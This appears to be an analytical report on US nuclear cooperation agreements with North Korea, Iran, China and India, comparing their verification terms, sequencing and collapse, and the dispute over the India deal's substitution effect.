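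North Korea had to freeze its Yongbyon reactor, its reprocessing plant and two larger reactors under construction within one month. It would store the 8,000 rods without reprocessing them, and would dismantle the old plants only as the new light-water reactors were finished. Critics pointed out that light-water reactors also produce plutonium, but North Korea would no longer have had a reprocessing plant to extract it and would have depended on imported enriched fuel.

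The IAEA could check the freeze well because it sealed the plants, installed cameras and kept inspectors at Yongbyon. American technicians helped pack the rods into canisters. The freeze stopped a programme that was about to become much larger, since the two unfinished reactors could have made more than 200 kilograms of plutonium a year. But North Korea did not have to account for its earlier plutonium until a significant portion of the reactor project was complete, just before the delivery of key nuclear components. For most of the time the deal was in force, inspectors could confirm that Yongbyon was idle but did not know whether North Korea already had a bomb.

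The Agreed Framework's other gap was enrichment, which it did not list among the frozen activities. It covered enrichment only indirectly, by referring to a 1992 declaration in which both Koreas had renounced enrichment plants. Inspectors had no right to search North Korea for such plants.

The reactors soon fell behind schedule. North Korea at first refused a South Korean design, the partners argued over money, and a North Korean submarine incursion and a missile launch over Japan interrupted the work. Fuel oil often arrived late because Congress was reluctant to pay for it. Builders poured the first concrete for a reactor in August 2002, when the plant should have been nearly complete.

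In October 2002 American diplomats confronted North Korea with intelligence that it was secretly buying equipment for enrichment. They reported that North Korean officials admitted it, but North Korea later denied having done so. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments the next month. In December North Korea broke the seals and expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the NPT. It reprocessed the 8,000 fuel rods and tested its first bomb in 2006.

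American officials conceded in 2007 that they were less sure how far the enrichment programme had got by 2002. North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall of centrifuges in 2010, so the programme's existence is no longer in doubt. North Korea broke at least the spirit of the deal first, probably in the late 1990s. But the American response ended a verified freeze on one route to the bomb because North Korea had cheated on another, which was years from producing anything.

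### Iran, 2015

Before its 1979 revolution, Iran was an American nuclear customer. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Cooperation Agreements and Nonproliferation* (2015) lists it among the countries whose 123 agreements later lapsed. In 2002 an opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz, and thirteen years of sanctions and talks followed. In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union.

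| | Before the deal | Under the deal | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed centrifuges | About 19,000 | 6,104, of which 5,060 could enrich uranium | 10 years |
| Highest enrichment | 20 percent, until early 2014 | 3.67 percent | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | About 10,000 kg | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Heavy-water reactor at Arak | Under construction, suited to making plutonium | Core removed and filled with concrete, reactor to be redesigned | No other heavy-water reactors for 15 years |

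The Obama administration calculated that these limits lengthened the time Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol and to let inspectors monitor its centrifuge workshops for 20 years and its uranium mills for 25. If Iran objected to an inspection of an undeclared site, the dispute had to be settled within 24 days. These terms covered much more than North Korea had accepted, because they extended to the places where a secret enrichment plant would have to get its machines and uranium.

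Annex III of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran covered civil nuclear cooperation. It envisaged help with the new Arak reactor, modern power reactors, fuel, nuclear medicine, safety and waste. Russia would help Iran convert part of the underground plant at Fordow to make isotopes for medicine and industry. But the annex set few quantities or deadlines, and American companies could not sell Iran reactors without a new 123 agreement. Iran mainly wanted sanctions relief, which would let it sell oil and recover tens of billions of dollars frozen abroad. The nuclear projects were still useful to both sides, because they gave Iranian scientists civilian work and foreign engineers a reason to be inside sensitive sites.

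Iran had to act before it got sanctions relief. By January 2016 it had removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia and disabled the core of its Arak reactor. The main sanctions ended the same day the IAEA confirmed these steps. In its regular reports over the next two years, the agency found that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits, except for slightly exceeding the heavy water ceiling twice in 2016.

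President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored the sanctions. He objected that key limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups, neither of which was a breach by Iran. Iran stayed within the limits for another year, began to exceed them in mid-2019, and was enriching uranium to 60 percent by 2021. The United States at first exempted foreign companies working at Arak and Fordow from the sanctions, but ended those exemptions in 2019 and 2020.

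In November 2026, Lovering wrote in *A Short Half-Life for the "Gold Standard"* that after six months of American war against Iran, Trump was insisting that any peace deal prohibit further enrichment. The United States had meanwhile signed a nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia that permits enrichment.

### China, 1981 to 1998: thirteen years between signature and trade

China had possessed the bomb since 1964. The United States used nuclear trade to try to stop China from helping other countries build their own, not to limit China's arsenal. Einhorn (1998), a senior State Department official, told Congress in *Einhorn on PRC Nonproliferation* that in the 1960s China had openly favoured the spread of nuclear weapons as a way to break the superpowers' hegemony. In the 1980s China gave Pakistan's weapons programme critical assistance.

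The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2015) describes the negotiations, which began in 1981 and sped up before President Reagan's visit to Beijing in April 1984, for which American officials wanted something to announce. China saw the American demand for a say over reprocessing as an infringement of its sovereignty. Kenneth Adelman, then head of the US arms control agency, said China "adamantly refused" IAEA safeguards on American supplies. The agreement signed in July 1985 therefore stated that safeguards were not required between two nuclear-weapon states. It provided for exchanges of information and visits, with the details to be settled later.

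China's promises about other countries were even looser. Premier Zhao Ziyang said in January 1984 that China did not help others develop nuclear weapons. When American negotiators wanted something more precise, their ambassador reportedly wrote down his own understanding of Chinese policy in a secret paper. Representative Edward Markey, the agreement's main opponent in the House, told a hearing that Chinese officials would not sign the paper but had "nodded their assent". Markey's suspicion was justified, because China went on helping Pakistan's uninspected programme after signing the agreement, as Einhorn later acknowledged.

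Congress approved the agreement in December 1985 but blocked exports until the president certified that the visits would effectively verify peaceful use, that China was not violating an American law against aiding weapons programmes, and that the United States remained free to refuse reprocessing. Neither Reagan nor George H. W. Bush issued the certification. After Chinese troops killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989, Congress suspended nuclear cooperation and added a demand for "clear and unequivocal assurances" that China was not helping other countries get nuclear weapons.

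Serious talks on these conditions began in early 1995. A few months later, a Chinese company sold Pakistan ring magnets, a component of enrichment centrifuges, and the sale might easily have ended the talks. In early 1996 Washington held up all Export-Import Bank loans to China for three months while the two governments resolved the dispute. In May 1996 China publicly promised not to assist uninspected nuclear facilities anywhere. In 1997 it issued its first nationwide controls on nuclear exports and joined the Zangger Committee, a group of NPT exporters that lists the items requiring safeguards. It also cancelled the sale of a uranium conversion plant to Iran, suspended the sale of two reactors, and promised in a confidential letter to start no new nuclear projects there.

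China's promise on Iran went beyond what the NPT required. Its projects there were under IAEA safeguards, and Einhorn acknowledged that they were limited to peaceful uses. Washington obtained the promise because China wanted American reactor technology and because President Jiang Zemin was about to make a state visit that both governments wanted to succeed.

President Clinton announced the decision to go ahead during that visit and signed the certifications in January 1998. Many in Congress were unconvinced. The House had voted 393 to 29 to extend its review from 30 days to 120, but the change did not become law. Some members wanted to wait a year to see whether China kept its word. Einhorn replied that China's behaviour would always be somewhat uncertain, and that trade would give the United States more influence over it, since each export needed a licence that Washington could refuse or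 revoke. Arms Control Association (1998) reports that Gary Samore, a White House official, also rejected the charge that the administration had compromised its goals. The agreement took practical effect in March 1998, almost thirteen years after it was signed.

### What the United States could check in China

The arrangements for visits are in a short memorandum that the two governments initialled in 1987 and signed in 1998. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Proposed Subsequent Arrangement Concerning Reciprocal Arrangements for Exchanges of Information and Visits* (1998) reproduces the text. China had to confirm each delivery within 30 days. On request, it would report the material's quantity, composition and location, and how much heat each reactor had generated. Americans could visit reactors once a year, during refuelling if possible, and everything else at least every two years. Diplomats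 would discuss any discrepancy. The arrangements were reciprocal, so China had the same rights over anything it supplied to the United States.

The department conceded that these were visits, less frequent than the IAEA's inspections of reactors. It argued that they were enough because China had separate military plants for making bomb material and so had little reason to misuse a civilian reactor. *Letter to Congressional Leaders on the China-United States Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (Clinton, 1998) similarly cited the limited scope of the trade and the absence of any legal requirement for safeguards in a nuclear-weapon state. The administration's argument for light checks was reasonable for uranium, but it depended on a judgement that China had little motive to cheat.

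| Chinese commitment | How the United States could check it | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful use of American supplies | Inventory data and visits | Little to inspect before 2015; later concern about technology |
| No aid to uninspected nuclear facilities (1996) | Intelligence | Einhorn knew of no transfers of equipment or material to Pakistan's uninspected programme by early 1998 |
| No new nuclear projects in Iran (1997) | Intelligence, cancelled sales | No nuclear cooperation found in public US intelligence reports covering 1997 to 2011 |
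| Effective export controls (1997) | Published rules, intelligence on individual sales | State companies improved; private ones kept selling dual-use goods |
| No transfer of American technology to third countries without consent | Written assurances for particular technologies | Dispute over the wording until 2003 |

Only the first commitment came with any right of access. For the others, the United States relied on Chinese promises and what its intelligence agencies could discover. The promise on Iran seems to have held for well over a decade, perhaps because a reactor or a conversion plant is hard to build in secret. Both Beijing and Washington found it much harder to track small companies selling valves or special metals. In 2015 a State Department official told the Senate that China lacked the political commitment and the enforcement staff to control such exports.

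In 2004 China joined the NSG, whose rules forbid reactor sales to a country without comprehensive safeguards. The other members let it finish projects it had already begun in Pakistan, but it then agreed to build three more reactors there. Washington considered this inconsistent with China's NSG commitments. China could answer that its 1996 promise covered only uninspected facilities, and that the new reactors would be under item-specific safeguards.

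### The 2015 renewal and the later restrictions

American companies had lobbied hard for the agreement, thinking the Chinese market might be worth $50 billion, but for several years they sold very little. The first export licence that the State Department had to report to Congress, in 2000, was for tantalite ore. The Energy Department held up 16 applications to export technology while the two governments argued over whether China should give one blanket assurance that it would not pass the technology on, or a separate assurance for each transfer. The governments agreed on a procedure in 2003.

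The large sale came in 2007, when Westinghouse agreed to supply four of its most advanced reactors, the AP1000, for a reported $8 billion. It also agreed to transfer the technology so that Chinese companies could build later units themselves. They soon developed a larger version, the CAP1400, which the contract allowed them to export to most countries under certain conditions. The first of the four reactors began producing electricity only in 2018, so there was no complete American power reactor to inspect during the yearly visits under the 1985 agreement, which expired in 2015.

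Its replacement runs for 30 years. It permits China to enrich American-supplied uranium to below 20 percent and to reprocess American fuel at sites under IAEA safeguards or eligible for them, subject to further arrangements. China may not use the resulting plutonium for military purposes. The agreement also added yearly lists of technologies and companies approved in advance, and measures to track material. Two senators introduced a resolution against it, but the review period ended without Congress blocking it.

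The Congressional Research Service thought China was unlikely to divert American material to weapons. It reasoned that China already had enough plutonium, had made it in dedicated military reactors, and would probably not expand its arsenal of roughly 250 warheads much in the near future. It also cited Australia, which had been selling China uranium since 2007 and reported that all of it was accounted for. The forecast about the arsenal was wrong, as China had around 600 warheads by 2025. This growth undermines one of the reasons for not worrying, though it does not show that China used American material to make the warheads.

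By then American officials were more concerned about know-how. The AP1000 has unusual sealed pumps, and a 2015 government assessment had raised the possibility that China could adapt them for nuclear submarines. On-site inventory checks can confirm that a pump is still in its power station, but not whether naval engineers have studied the drawings. The year after the renewal, US prosecutors charged the state-owned China General Nuclear Power Corporation (CGN) with conspiring to obtain American nuclear expertise without authorisation. An American engineer pleaded guilty in January 2017.

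In October 2018 the Trump administration announced measures against what it called China's illegal diversion of civil nuclear technology. The Congressional Research Service's *New U.S. Policy Regarding Nuclear Exports to China* (2018) reports that officials feared China would use American designs to improve submarine reactors, floating power stations for the South China Sea, or reactors on disputed islands there. These were mostly warnings about what China might do, and the officials gave no public example of a reactor or fuel supplied under the agreement serving a military purpose. They said new intelligence indicated that the risk had grown since 2015.

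The new rules, in the U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S. Policy Framework on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with China*, left the agreement in place. The United States would normally license fuel and parts for reactors already under construction, but would normally refuse new technology, advanced reactor designs and almost anything for CGN. The department would also presume against exports "related to direct economic competition with the United States", such as parts for China's own Hualong One reactor.

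Chinese officials had some reason to resent that last rule. In 1984, according to American officials at the time, the United States had agreed not to use its rights over nuclear fuel to hold back China's industry out of commercial rivalry. The new policy probably broke no commitment, because it applied to export licences rather than fuel rights and the 1985 agreement had expired. But because it combined a security complaint with a commercial one, China could not easily tell what behaviour would restore the trade.

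The United States continued to tighten its restrictions on nuclear trade with China. In 2019 it put CGN and three subsidiaries on a trade blacklist for helping to acquire technology for military use, NucNet reported. In 2021 regulators suspended shipments of radioactive materials to CGN, which Arms Control Association's *U.S. Suspends Nuclear Trade With Chinese Group* (2021) attributes to concern about China's growing weapons programme. In August 2023 the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2023) began requiring a specific licence to export nuclear material to China for nuclear use. During the 2025 trade war, the Commerce Department suspended licences for nuclear power-station parts, according to a Reuters report in the Oman Observer, *US suspends licenses to ship nuclear plant parts to China* (2025).

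By then China no longer depended much on American suppliers. The American Nuclear Society's *Comments on U.S. nuclear export controls on China* (2025) cites an analyst affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences who says American curbs on chips "have real teeth" but those on nuclear equipment do not, because China has replaced so many imported parts. The analyst has an obvious national interest in that conclusion, but the AP1000 contract was meant to help China replace imports. Einhorn's 1998 argument that licences would give Washington lasting influence held only while China needed what they covered.

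The China agreement is the nearest nuclear precedent for a technology bargain between the United States and China, and its terms were modest. China changed how it dealt with Pakistan and Iran, and let Americans look at what they had sold it. It accepted no limit on its own weapons and no inspection of the plants that made them. A chip bargain that restricted how China develops AI at home would require considerably more of China.

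### Who moved first, and who left

| Deal | First step by the recipient | What it received | How the deal ended or weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, 1956 | A promise of peaceful use | Reactor and heavy water, at the start | India's test in 1974 |
| North Korea, 1994 | Froze its plutonium plants within a month | Fuel oil for eight years, no reactors | North Korea's secret enrichment, then the end of the oil and of inspections |
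| Iran, 2015 | Removed centrifuges and shipped out uranium | Sanctions relief for about two years, limited nuclear cooperation | American withdrawal in 2018, while Iran was complying |
| China, 1985 | Pledges and export rules in 1996 and 1997 | Licences from 1998, reactors under a 2007 contract | Still in force after renewal, with American restrictions since 2018 |

After CIRUS, suppliers learned to withhold the main benefit until the recipient had changed its behaviour, as North Korea, Iran and China all had to do. This protected the United States from another CIRUS but moved the risk to the recipient. North Korea kept its reactors frozen for eight years and never got the new ones. Iran gave up most of its enriched uranium and still lost the sanctions relief.

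Recipients protected themselves by giving up things they could get back. North Korea broke the seals at Yongbyon within weeks, and the 8,000 fuel rods were still there to reprocess. Iran stored its remaining centrifuges under monitoring and kept its engineers employed. The uranium it shipped abroad took longer to replace, which is one reason Iran did not exceed the limits immediately after the American withdrawal hurt its economy. Technology was the hardest benefit for suppliers to take back once transferred. The United States could stop oil shipments and restore sanctions within months, but China will keep what it learned from the AP1000 reactor.

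Domestic politics in Washington also affected whether the deals lasted. The deals with North Korea and Iran were political commitments that Congress never approved as treaties, so little stopped a later president who disliked the terms from leaving. Congress put the China agreement through formal reviews in 1985, 1998 and 2015. This process delayed cooperation by thirteen years, but it may help explain why no president has ended the agreement. An equally important reason may be that little was at stake in staying, since Washington could restrict the trade almost completely without leaving the agreement.

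## 2005 to 2009: the terms of the US–India deal and the dispute over them

India had never joined the NPT, and after five more nuclear tests in May 1998 hardly anyone expected it to disarm. It could not join as a recognised weapon state either, because its first test came seven years after the treaty's cutoff date. The suppliers, who had tightened their system since 1974, therefore applied their rule on comprehensive safeguards to India, and accepting it would have opened the weapons programme to inspectors. Ramachandran, writing in the journal of an Indian defence institute, notes that the rule applied even to fuel and to complete power stations built by a foreign company.

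The ban hurt because India was short of uranium. In *Fissile Materials in South Asia and the Implications of the U.S.-India Nuclear Deal*, Mian, Nayyar and colleagues (2006) estimated that India needed about 475 tonnes of domestic uranium a year: 430 for power stations, 35 for the two reactors that made plutonium for weapons, and 10 for enrichment. Indian mines produced less than 300 tonnes. The atomic energy department ran its reactors below capacity and drew on old stocks, which Mian and colleagues expected to run out by 2007. Shortly after the deal was announced, an Indian official told the BBC that the government had been desperate.

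The Bush administration wanted India as a partner. In January 2004 the two governments had agreed to work together on space, missile defence, high technology and civilian nuclear energy. An American official quoted by the Arms Control Association said the goal was to help India become a major world power and that Washington understood the military implications. Many supporters of the deal also saw India as a counterweight to China. The United States could therefore accept a deal that did not stop India from expanding its arsenal, which it would be very unlikely to do for a rival.

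### From the joint statement to the first inspections

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 18, 2005 | President Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh issue a joint statement in Washington |
| March 2, 2006 | They announce agreement on India's separation plan in New Delhi |
| December 18, 2006 | Bush signs the Hyde Act, which allows an exception for India in US law |
| July 2007 | Negotiators finish the 123 agreement |
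| August 1, 2008 | The IAEA Board of Governors approves India's safeguards agreement |
| September 6, 2008 | The NSG exempts India from its rule on comprehensive safeguards |
| October 8, 2008 | Bush signs the law approving the 123 agreement |
| May 11, 2009 | The safeguards agreement enters into force |

In the joint statement, Bush promised to seek changes in American law and in the suppliers' rules so that India could buy reactors and fuel. Singh promised to separate civilian from military facilities, put the civilian ones under safeguards and adopt an Additional Protocol for them. India would also continue its moratorium on nuclear tests, which Outlook India's *Joint Statement of July 18, 2005* describes as voluntary and unilateral. India would support a treaty to end the production of bomb material, but it did not promise to stop producing it in the meantime.

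Congress gave its consent in two stages. The Hyde Act let the president waive the comprehensive safeguards requirement for India. Before doing so, he had to determine, among other things, that India had a credible separation plan, that it had negotiated a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, and that the NSG had agreed to an exemption by consensus. Congress then had to approve the 123 agreement.

The deal almost failed in India. Communist parties, whose votes kept Singh in office, objected to closer ties with Washington and withdrew their support in July 2008. Singh won a confidence vote later that month, and the remaining international approvals followed within seven weeks.

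India had to do less in advance than North Korea, Iran or China. It had already tightened its export controls, but suppliers lifted the trade ban before India had placed any additional reactors under inspection, and India had until 2014 to finish adding them.

### The separation plan

India's Ministry of External Affairs published the plan in 2006 as *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005*. The ministry explained that India's weapons programme had grown out of its research on nuclear power, so the two shared sites, staff and equipment. India would list a facility as civilian only if inspections there would not harm national security. Even a facility that did no military work would stay off the list if it stood inside a larger site of "strategic significance".

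| | Open to inspection | Outside inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Power reactors | Tarapur 1–2, Rajasthan 1–6, Kakrapar 1–2, Narora 1–2, Kudankulam 1–2 | Tarapur 3–4, Madras 1–2, Kaiga 1–4 |
| Breeder reactors | None | The test reactor and the prototype, both at Kalpakkam |
| Research reactors | The fuel core of Apsara, from 2010 | Dhruva, and CIRUS until its closure in 2010 |
| Fuel production | Listed parts of the Nuclear Fuel Complex at Hyderabad | Enrichment plants and the rest of the complex |
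| Used fuel | Storage pools at Tarapur and Rajasthan; the Tarapur reprocessing plant for limited periods | The reprocessing plants at Trombay and Kalpakkam |
| Heavy water | None | All plants, including three that India would call civilian |

The plan opened to inspection 14 of the 22 ordinary power reactors that India was operating or building. The ministry said this would raise the inspected share of capacity from 19 to 65 percent by 2014. Both figures are correct, but they exaggerate the concession because they are shares of different totals. The four reactors already under safeguards made up 620 of the 3,310 megawatts then operating, or 19 percent. By the plan's completion, the 14 reactors would make up 4,380 of 6,730 megawatts, or 65 percent. The 4,380 megawatts include two large Russian reactors under construction at Kudankulam, which India had already agreed to put under safeguards.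 Dawn's *US-India nuclear accord* reported at the time that six of the 14 reactors were already under safeguards or committed to them. Without the deal, the inspected share would have reached 39 percent. The deal added eight Indian-built reactors of 220 megawatts each, or 26 percent of capacity.

The deal left a larger gap for future reactors. India promised to put every future civilian reactor under safeguards, including civilian breeders, but kept "the sole right" to decide which reactors were civilian. It could classify any reactor it built itself as military, but not an imported one, since suppliers would sell only to inspected facilities.

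The hardest argument was over the breeder reactors. A breeder runs on plutonium, and a blanket of uranium around its core absorbs stray neutrons and turns into more plutonium. This plutonium is very pure and well suited to weapons. India said its breeders were still at the research stage and that inspections would interfere with the work. Mian and colleagues answer that IAEA safeguards had not noticeably hindered breeders in Germany or Japan. They also quote Anil Kakodkar, the head of India's atomic energy department, who said in February 2006 that the breeders had to stay off the civilian list both for energy security and for the nuclear deterrent. The deterrent is a much more plausible reason than the worry about research.

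India got most of what it wanted in these talks. The Arms Control Association's *Bush, Singh Advance Nuclear Deal* reports that Singh had given the 65 percent figure in a speech to Parliament three days before Bush accepted it. Einhorn, who had defended the China agreement before Congress in 1998 and was now at the research centre CSIS, testified that India had obtained "virtually all that they wanted". He described the American gains as largely speculative, based on the hope that a stronger partnership would bring benefits later.

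### The safeguards agreement

The IAEA's *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (INFCIRC/754, 2009) is an item-specific agreement. In *India-IAEA Safeguards Agreement Fact Sheet*, the Indian strategic analyst Chellaney (2008) found that it largely follows the 1960s model for such agreements and has few features made for India. He meant this as a complaint, because he thought India deserved terms closer to those of the recognised weapon states.

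When India signed its safeguards agreement with the IAEA in February 2009, the annex for listing inspected facilities was empty. India would declare its civilian facilities once it had decided that conditions were right, then add each one to the list by written notice, "on the basis of its sole determination". The IAEA published the first addition in November 2009. The agency also agreed not to interfere with anything India produced or developed independently of the agreement, including its nuclear weapons.

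The rules for the listed facilities are fairly strict. Safeguards cover each facility, all material India uses or produces there, and later generations of plutonium made from that material. This includes plutonium made from India's own uranium in an inspected reactor. Inspection rights grow with the amount of material. A 220-megawatt reactor makes about 120 kg of plutonium a year in normal use, twice the level at which inspectors gain a right of access at all times.

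India also cannot remove a listed reactor from safeguards on its own. Safeguards on a facility end only after India and the IAEA jointly determine that it is no longer usable for relevant nuclear work, and the agreement has no clause allowing one side to withdraw. India thus accepted permanent inspection of part of its programme, which the recognised weapon states never did, in return for keeping inspectors out of the rest.

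The preamble makes this permanence less certain. It describes reliable access to foreign fuel, and support for a reserve to last the lifetime of India's reactors, as "an essential basis" of India's consent. It adds that India "may take corrective measures" to keep its civilian reactors running if foreign supplies stop. Nobody defined that phrase, which might mean buying from another country, using up the reserve or burning Indian uranium. Critics feared it meant taking reactors out of safeguards, most likely if suppliers cut off fuel after a nuclear test.

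The critics' reading is legally weak. A preamble can help interpret a treaty, but it does not normally create a right that the binding articles exclude, and these articles require the IAEA's consent to end safeguards. The phrase still gave India a political argument. India's 2006 plan had offered inspection "in perpetuity" only after listing American assurances about fuel, so Indian officials could claim that India had made the offer on the assumption that supply would also be permanent. India had particular reason to want such language after the United States stopped supplying fuel for Tarapur.

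India's Additional Protocol was much weaker than the safeguards agreement. It mainly requires reports on nuclear exports and does not give inspectors the wider access to undeclared places that the standard protocol provides. Such access would have made little sense in India, whose undeclared bomb plants were common knowledge. India ratified the protocol only in 2014, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *India ratifies an additional protocol and will safeguard two more nuclear power reactors* (2014).

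### The suppliers' exemption

The NSG decides by consensus, so any of its 45 members could have blocked the exemption for India. A first meeting in August 2008 ended without agreement, and New Zealand's disarmament minister, Phil Goff, said members would discuss a revised draft in September (*US-India civil nuclear agreement*, Scoop, 2008). WILPF, a women's peace organisation that opposed the exemption, accused the United States of strong-arming six governments that had objected. On September 5, during the second meeting, India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, tried to reassure the objectors by repeating India's commitment to disarmament and non-proliferation (*Statement by External Affairs Minister of India Shri Pranab Mukherjee*, 2008). Members adopted the exemption the next day.

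The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2008) waived its requirement of comprehensive safeguards for exports to Indian civilian facilities under IAEA inspection. It left its other guidelines in force, including the instruction to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. Members agreed to tell each other about the sales they approved.

The group based its decision on seven steps that India had taken or promised, including the separation plan, stronger export controls and the test moratorium. It did not require trade to stop automatically if India went back on any of them. If any member thinks circumstances require it, the member governments must meet and act under paragraph 16 of their guidelines. That paragraph lists a nuclear explosion as a reason for prompt consultation and ending supplies as one possible response. However, Russia or France might respond to a test differently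 from the United States.

### What would follow another Indian test

Neither the safeguards agreement nor the 123 agreement prohibits India from testing nuclear weapons. India never signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and insisted that its moratorium on testing was its own decision. The Arms Control Association reports that during the negotiations India sought terms that would prevent suppliers from cutting off fuel and reactors after a test.

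American law is stricter. The 1978 rule halting nuclear exports after a nuclear test applies to India, which American law counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state. The president can make an exception if stopping exports would seriously harm non-proliferation or American security, but Congress has time to review the exception. The Hyde Act excused India's past tests, but its waivers would lapse if India tested again. It also made it American policy to discourage other suppliers from replacing any American exports that were stopped. An amendment by Senator Barack Obama added that India's fuel reserve should match its reactors' reasonable operating needs, so that India could not stockpile decades of fuel and then test without fear of a cutoff.

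The 123 agreement is more accommodating. Either government can end it with a year's notice and can stop cooperation sooner if talks fail. If the United States then uses its right to take back what it supplied, it must pay fair market value and consider the effect on India's electricity supply. The two governments also agreed to consider whether the actions that led to the break were a response to a changed security environment or to similar actions by other states. India could use that clause to argue for leniency if it tested a nuclear weapon after China or Pakistan did.

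The two governments gave their legislatures different accounts of what the deal promised about fuel. The agreement repeats American promises of March 2006, under which the United States and India would jointly convene friendly supplier countries such as Russia, France and Britain to restore fuel supplies if they failed. Indian officials presented this as protection against any interruption. Bush informed Congress in September 2008 that the promises were political and not legally binding, and the State Department had already told a House committee that they would not shield India from the consequences of a nuclear test. Mukherjee held that India had a right to test and other countries had a right to react.

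If India resumed testing, the reaction might well be milder than American law suggests. Hibbs (2010), in *Moving Forward on the U.S.-India Nuclear Deal*, argued that after the agreement India might not worry about international sanctions if it tested again. After the exemption India could buy from several countries, and suppliers with half-finished reactors and unpaid bills would have reasons to overlook a test. India would still risk much more than it did in 1998, when it had almost no nuclear trade to lose.

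Reprocessing took longer to settle. In the 123 agreement, the United States consented in principle to India reprocessing American-supplied fuel, but only in a new plant under IAEA safeguards. The detailed terms followed in March 2010. Chellaney (2010), in *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement*, notes that the terms covered two plants that India had yet to build, although used American fuel had been piling up at Tarapur for nearly 40 years.

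### The substitution effect

The critics' central objection was that imported uranium in India's civilian reactors would free Indian uranium for bombs, even if India kept every promise and all the foreign material stayed under inspection. This is the substitution effect, in which imports meet a state's civilian needs and free its own resources for military use. K. Subrahmanyam, an Indian strategist and former head of the National Security Advisory Board, wrote in December 2005 that India should classify as many power reactors as possible as civilian, run them on imported uranium, and save its own uranium to make plutonium for weapons.

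Mian and colleagues, four physicists from India and Pakistan, worked out how large the effect could be. They began with the eight power reactors India was keeping outside inspection. These use heavy water and natural uranium, like CIRUS, and the operator can change their fuel while they run. Fuel left in for a long time yields a lot of electricity, but its plutonium accumulates isotopes that make bomb design harder. Fuel removed early contains plutonium ideal for weapons, but the reactor then needs far more uranium.

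The calculation for one 220-megawatt reactor assumes that the plant turns 29 percent of its heat into electricity and runs at 80 percent of capacity.

1. Heat output: 220 ÷ 0.29 = about 759 megawatts.
2. Heat produced in a year: 759 × 365 × 0.8 = about 222,000 megawatt-days.
3. Uranium used: each tonne gives 1,000 megawatt-days before early removal, so 222,000 ÷ 1,000 = 222 tonnes.
4. Plutonium produced: each tonne then contains about 0.9 kg, so 222 × 0.9 = about 200 kg.

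This is enough for 40 bombs at the study's figure of 5 kg each. CIRUS and Dhruva together made about 32 kg a year. In normal operation, each tonne of fuel would produce 7,000 megawatt-days and the reactor would need only 32 tonnes a year. Making weapon plutonium would therefore take an extra 190 tonnes of uranium a year, nearly two-thirds of what India was mining in 2006.

The study then estimated whether imports could free that much. It assumed that a planned mine at Nalgonda in southern India would open and that all the reactors due for inspection would run on foreign fuel after 2014.

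| Indian uranium supply and demand after 2014 | Tonnes a year |
|---|---|
| Needed by the eight uninspected power reactors | 338 |
| Needed by Dhruva and for enrichment | About 40 |
| Total with imports | About 380 |
| Extra need if the inspected heavy-water reactors also used Indian uranium | About 300 |
| Total without imports | About 680 |
| Expected output of Indian mines | 450 to 500 |

Without imports, India would be short by roughly 180 to 230 tonnes of uranium a year. With them, it would have 70 to 120 tonnes to spare. At 0.9 kg of weapon plutonium per tonne, the surplus could produce about 60 to 100 kg a year, enough for 12 to 20 bombs. India could make weapon plutonium without converting a whole reactor by removing only part of the fuel early. Reusing uranium recovered from spent fuel would cut the extra uranium needed for a fully converted reactor from 190 tonnes to about 130.

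Much larger figures circulated in the debate. The July 2006 review draft of *Fissile material in South Asia and implications of US-India nuclear deal* concluded that the deal would let India go from making about 7 bombs' worth of plutonium a year to 40 or 50. More than half of that increase would come from the prototype breeder, which the physicists expected to produce 130 to 140 kg a year. According to the published paper, the breeder would have stayed outside safeguards without any deal, and only the extra plutonium from power reactors results directly from the deal. The breeder still worries Pakistan, as South Asian Voices (2026) reports, but it shows what the negotiators failed to limit and should not count towards the substitution effect.

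### The supporters' replies

*Atoms for War* (Tellis, 2006) is the most detailed defence of the deal. Tellis had advised the State Department during the negotiations and so had a stake in the result, but the two sides barely disagree about the physics. Tellis calculated that a 220-megawatt reactor running at 73 percent of capacity would need 203 tonnes of uranium and yield 178 kg of weapon plutonium. The two sides disagree about whether uranium was limiting India's arsenal, and whether India would ever run a power reactor to make weapon plutonium.

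Tellis estimated that India's weapon reactors, CIRUS and Dhruva, needed only 31 to 38 tonnes of uranium a year, compared with 478 tonnes for its power reactors. India had nearly 55,000 tonnes of reasonably assured reserves. About a fiftieth of that would supply the weapon reactors for decades and, with existing stocks, give India 200 to 250 bombs. Tellis blamed the uranium shortage on government decisions in the early 1990s that had held back mines and mills, and he expected it to end within several years. India was also reprocessing much less fuel for weapons than its plants could handle, which Tellis took as a sign that it did not want the largest possible arsenal.

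Using power reactors for bombs would also be awkward. The refuelling machines work in intense radiation and often break down even at their normal pace. Tellis thought they would have to work nearly five times as hard, while Mian and colleagues estimated seven times and accepted that this could limit the scheme. India would also need a bigger fuel factory, and would lose electricity it badly wanted if the machines could not keep up. Tellis thought India was far more likely to build another research reactor like Dhruva. He believed India's own uranium reserves were enough for every plan except running all eight uninspected power reactors for weapons throughout their lives, which he dismissed as fantasy.

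Tellis is convincing about the arsenal India already had. In a shortage, a government that valued its deterrent would probably have shut down power stations before it shut down two small reactors that used about 7 percent of the uranium. But his point about reserves in the ground does not rebut the study's point about annual supply. Even with the new mine, India would have lacked enough uranium for all its reactors, so each tonne diverted to a larger weapons programme would have meant less electricity. Imports removed much of that trade-off, which made a rapid expansion easier without making it necessary or even likely. How much this mattered depended on Indian intentions that nobody outside the government could check.

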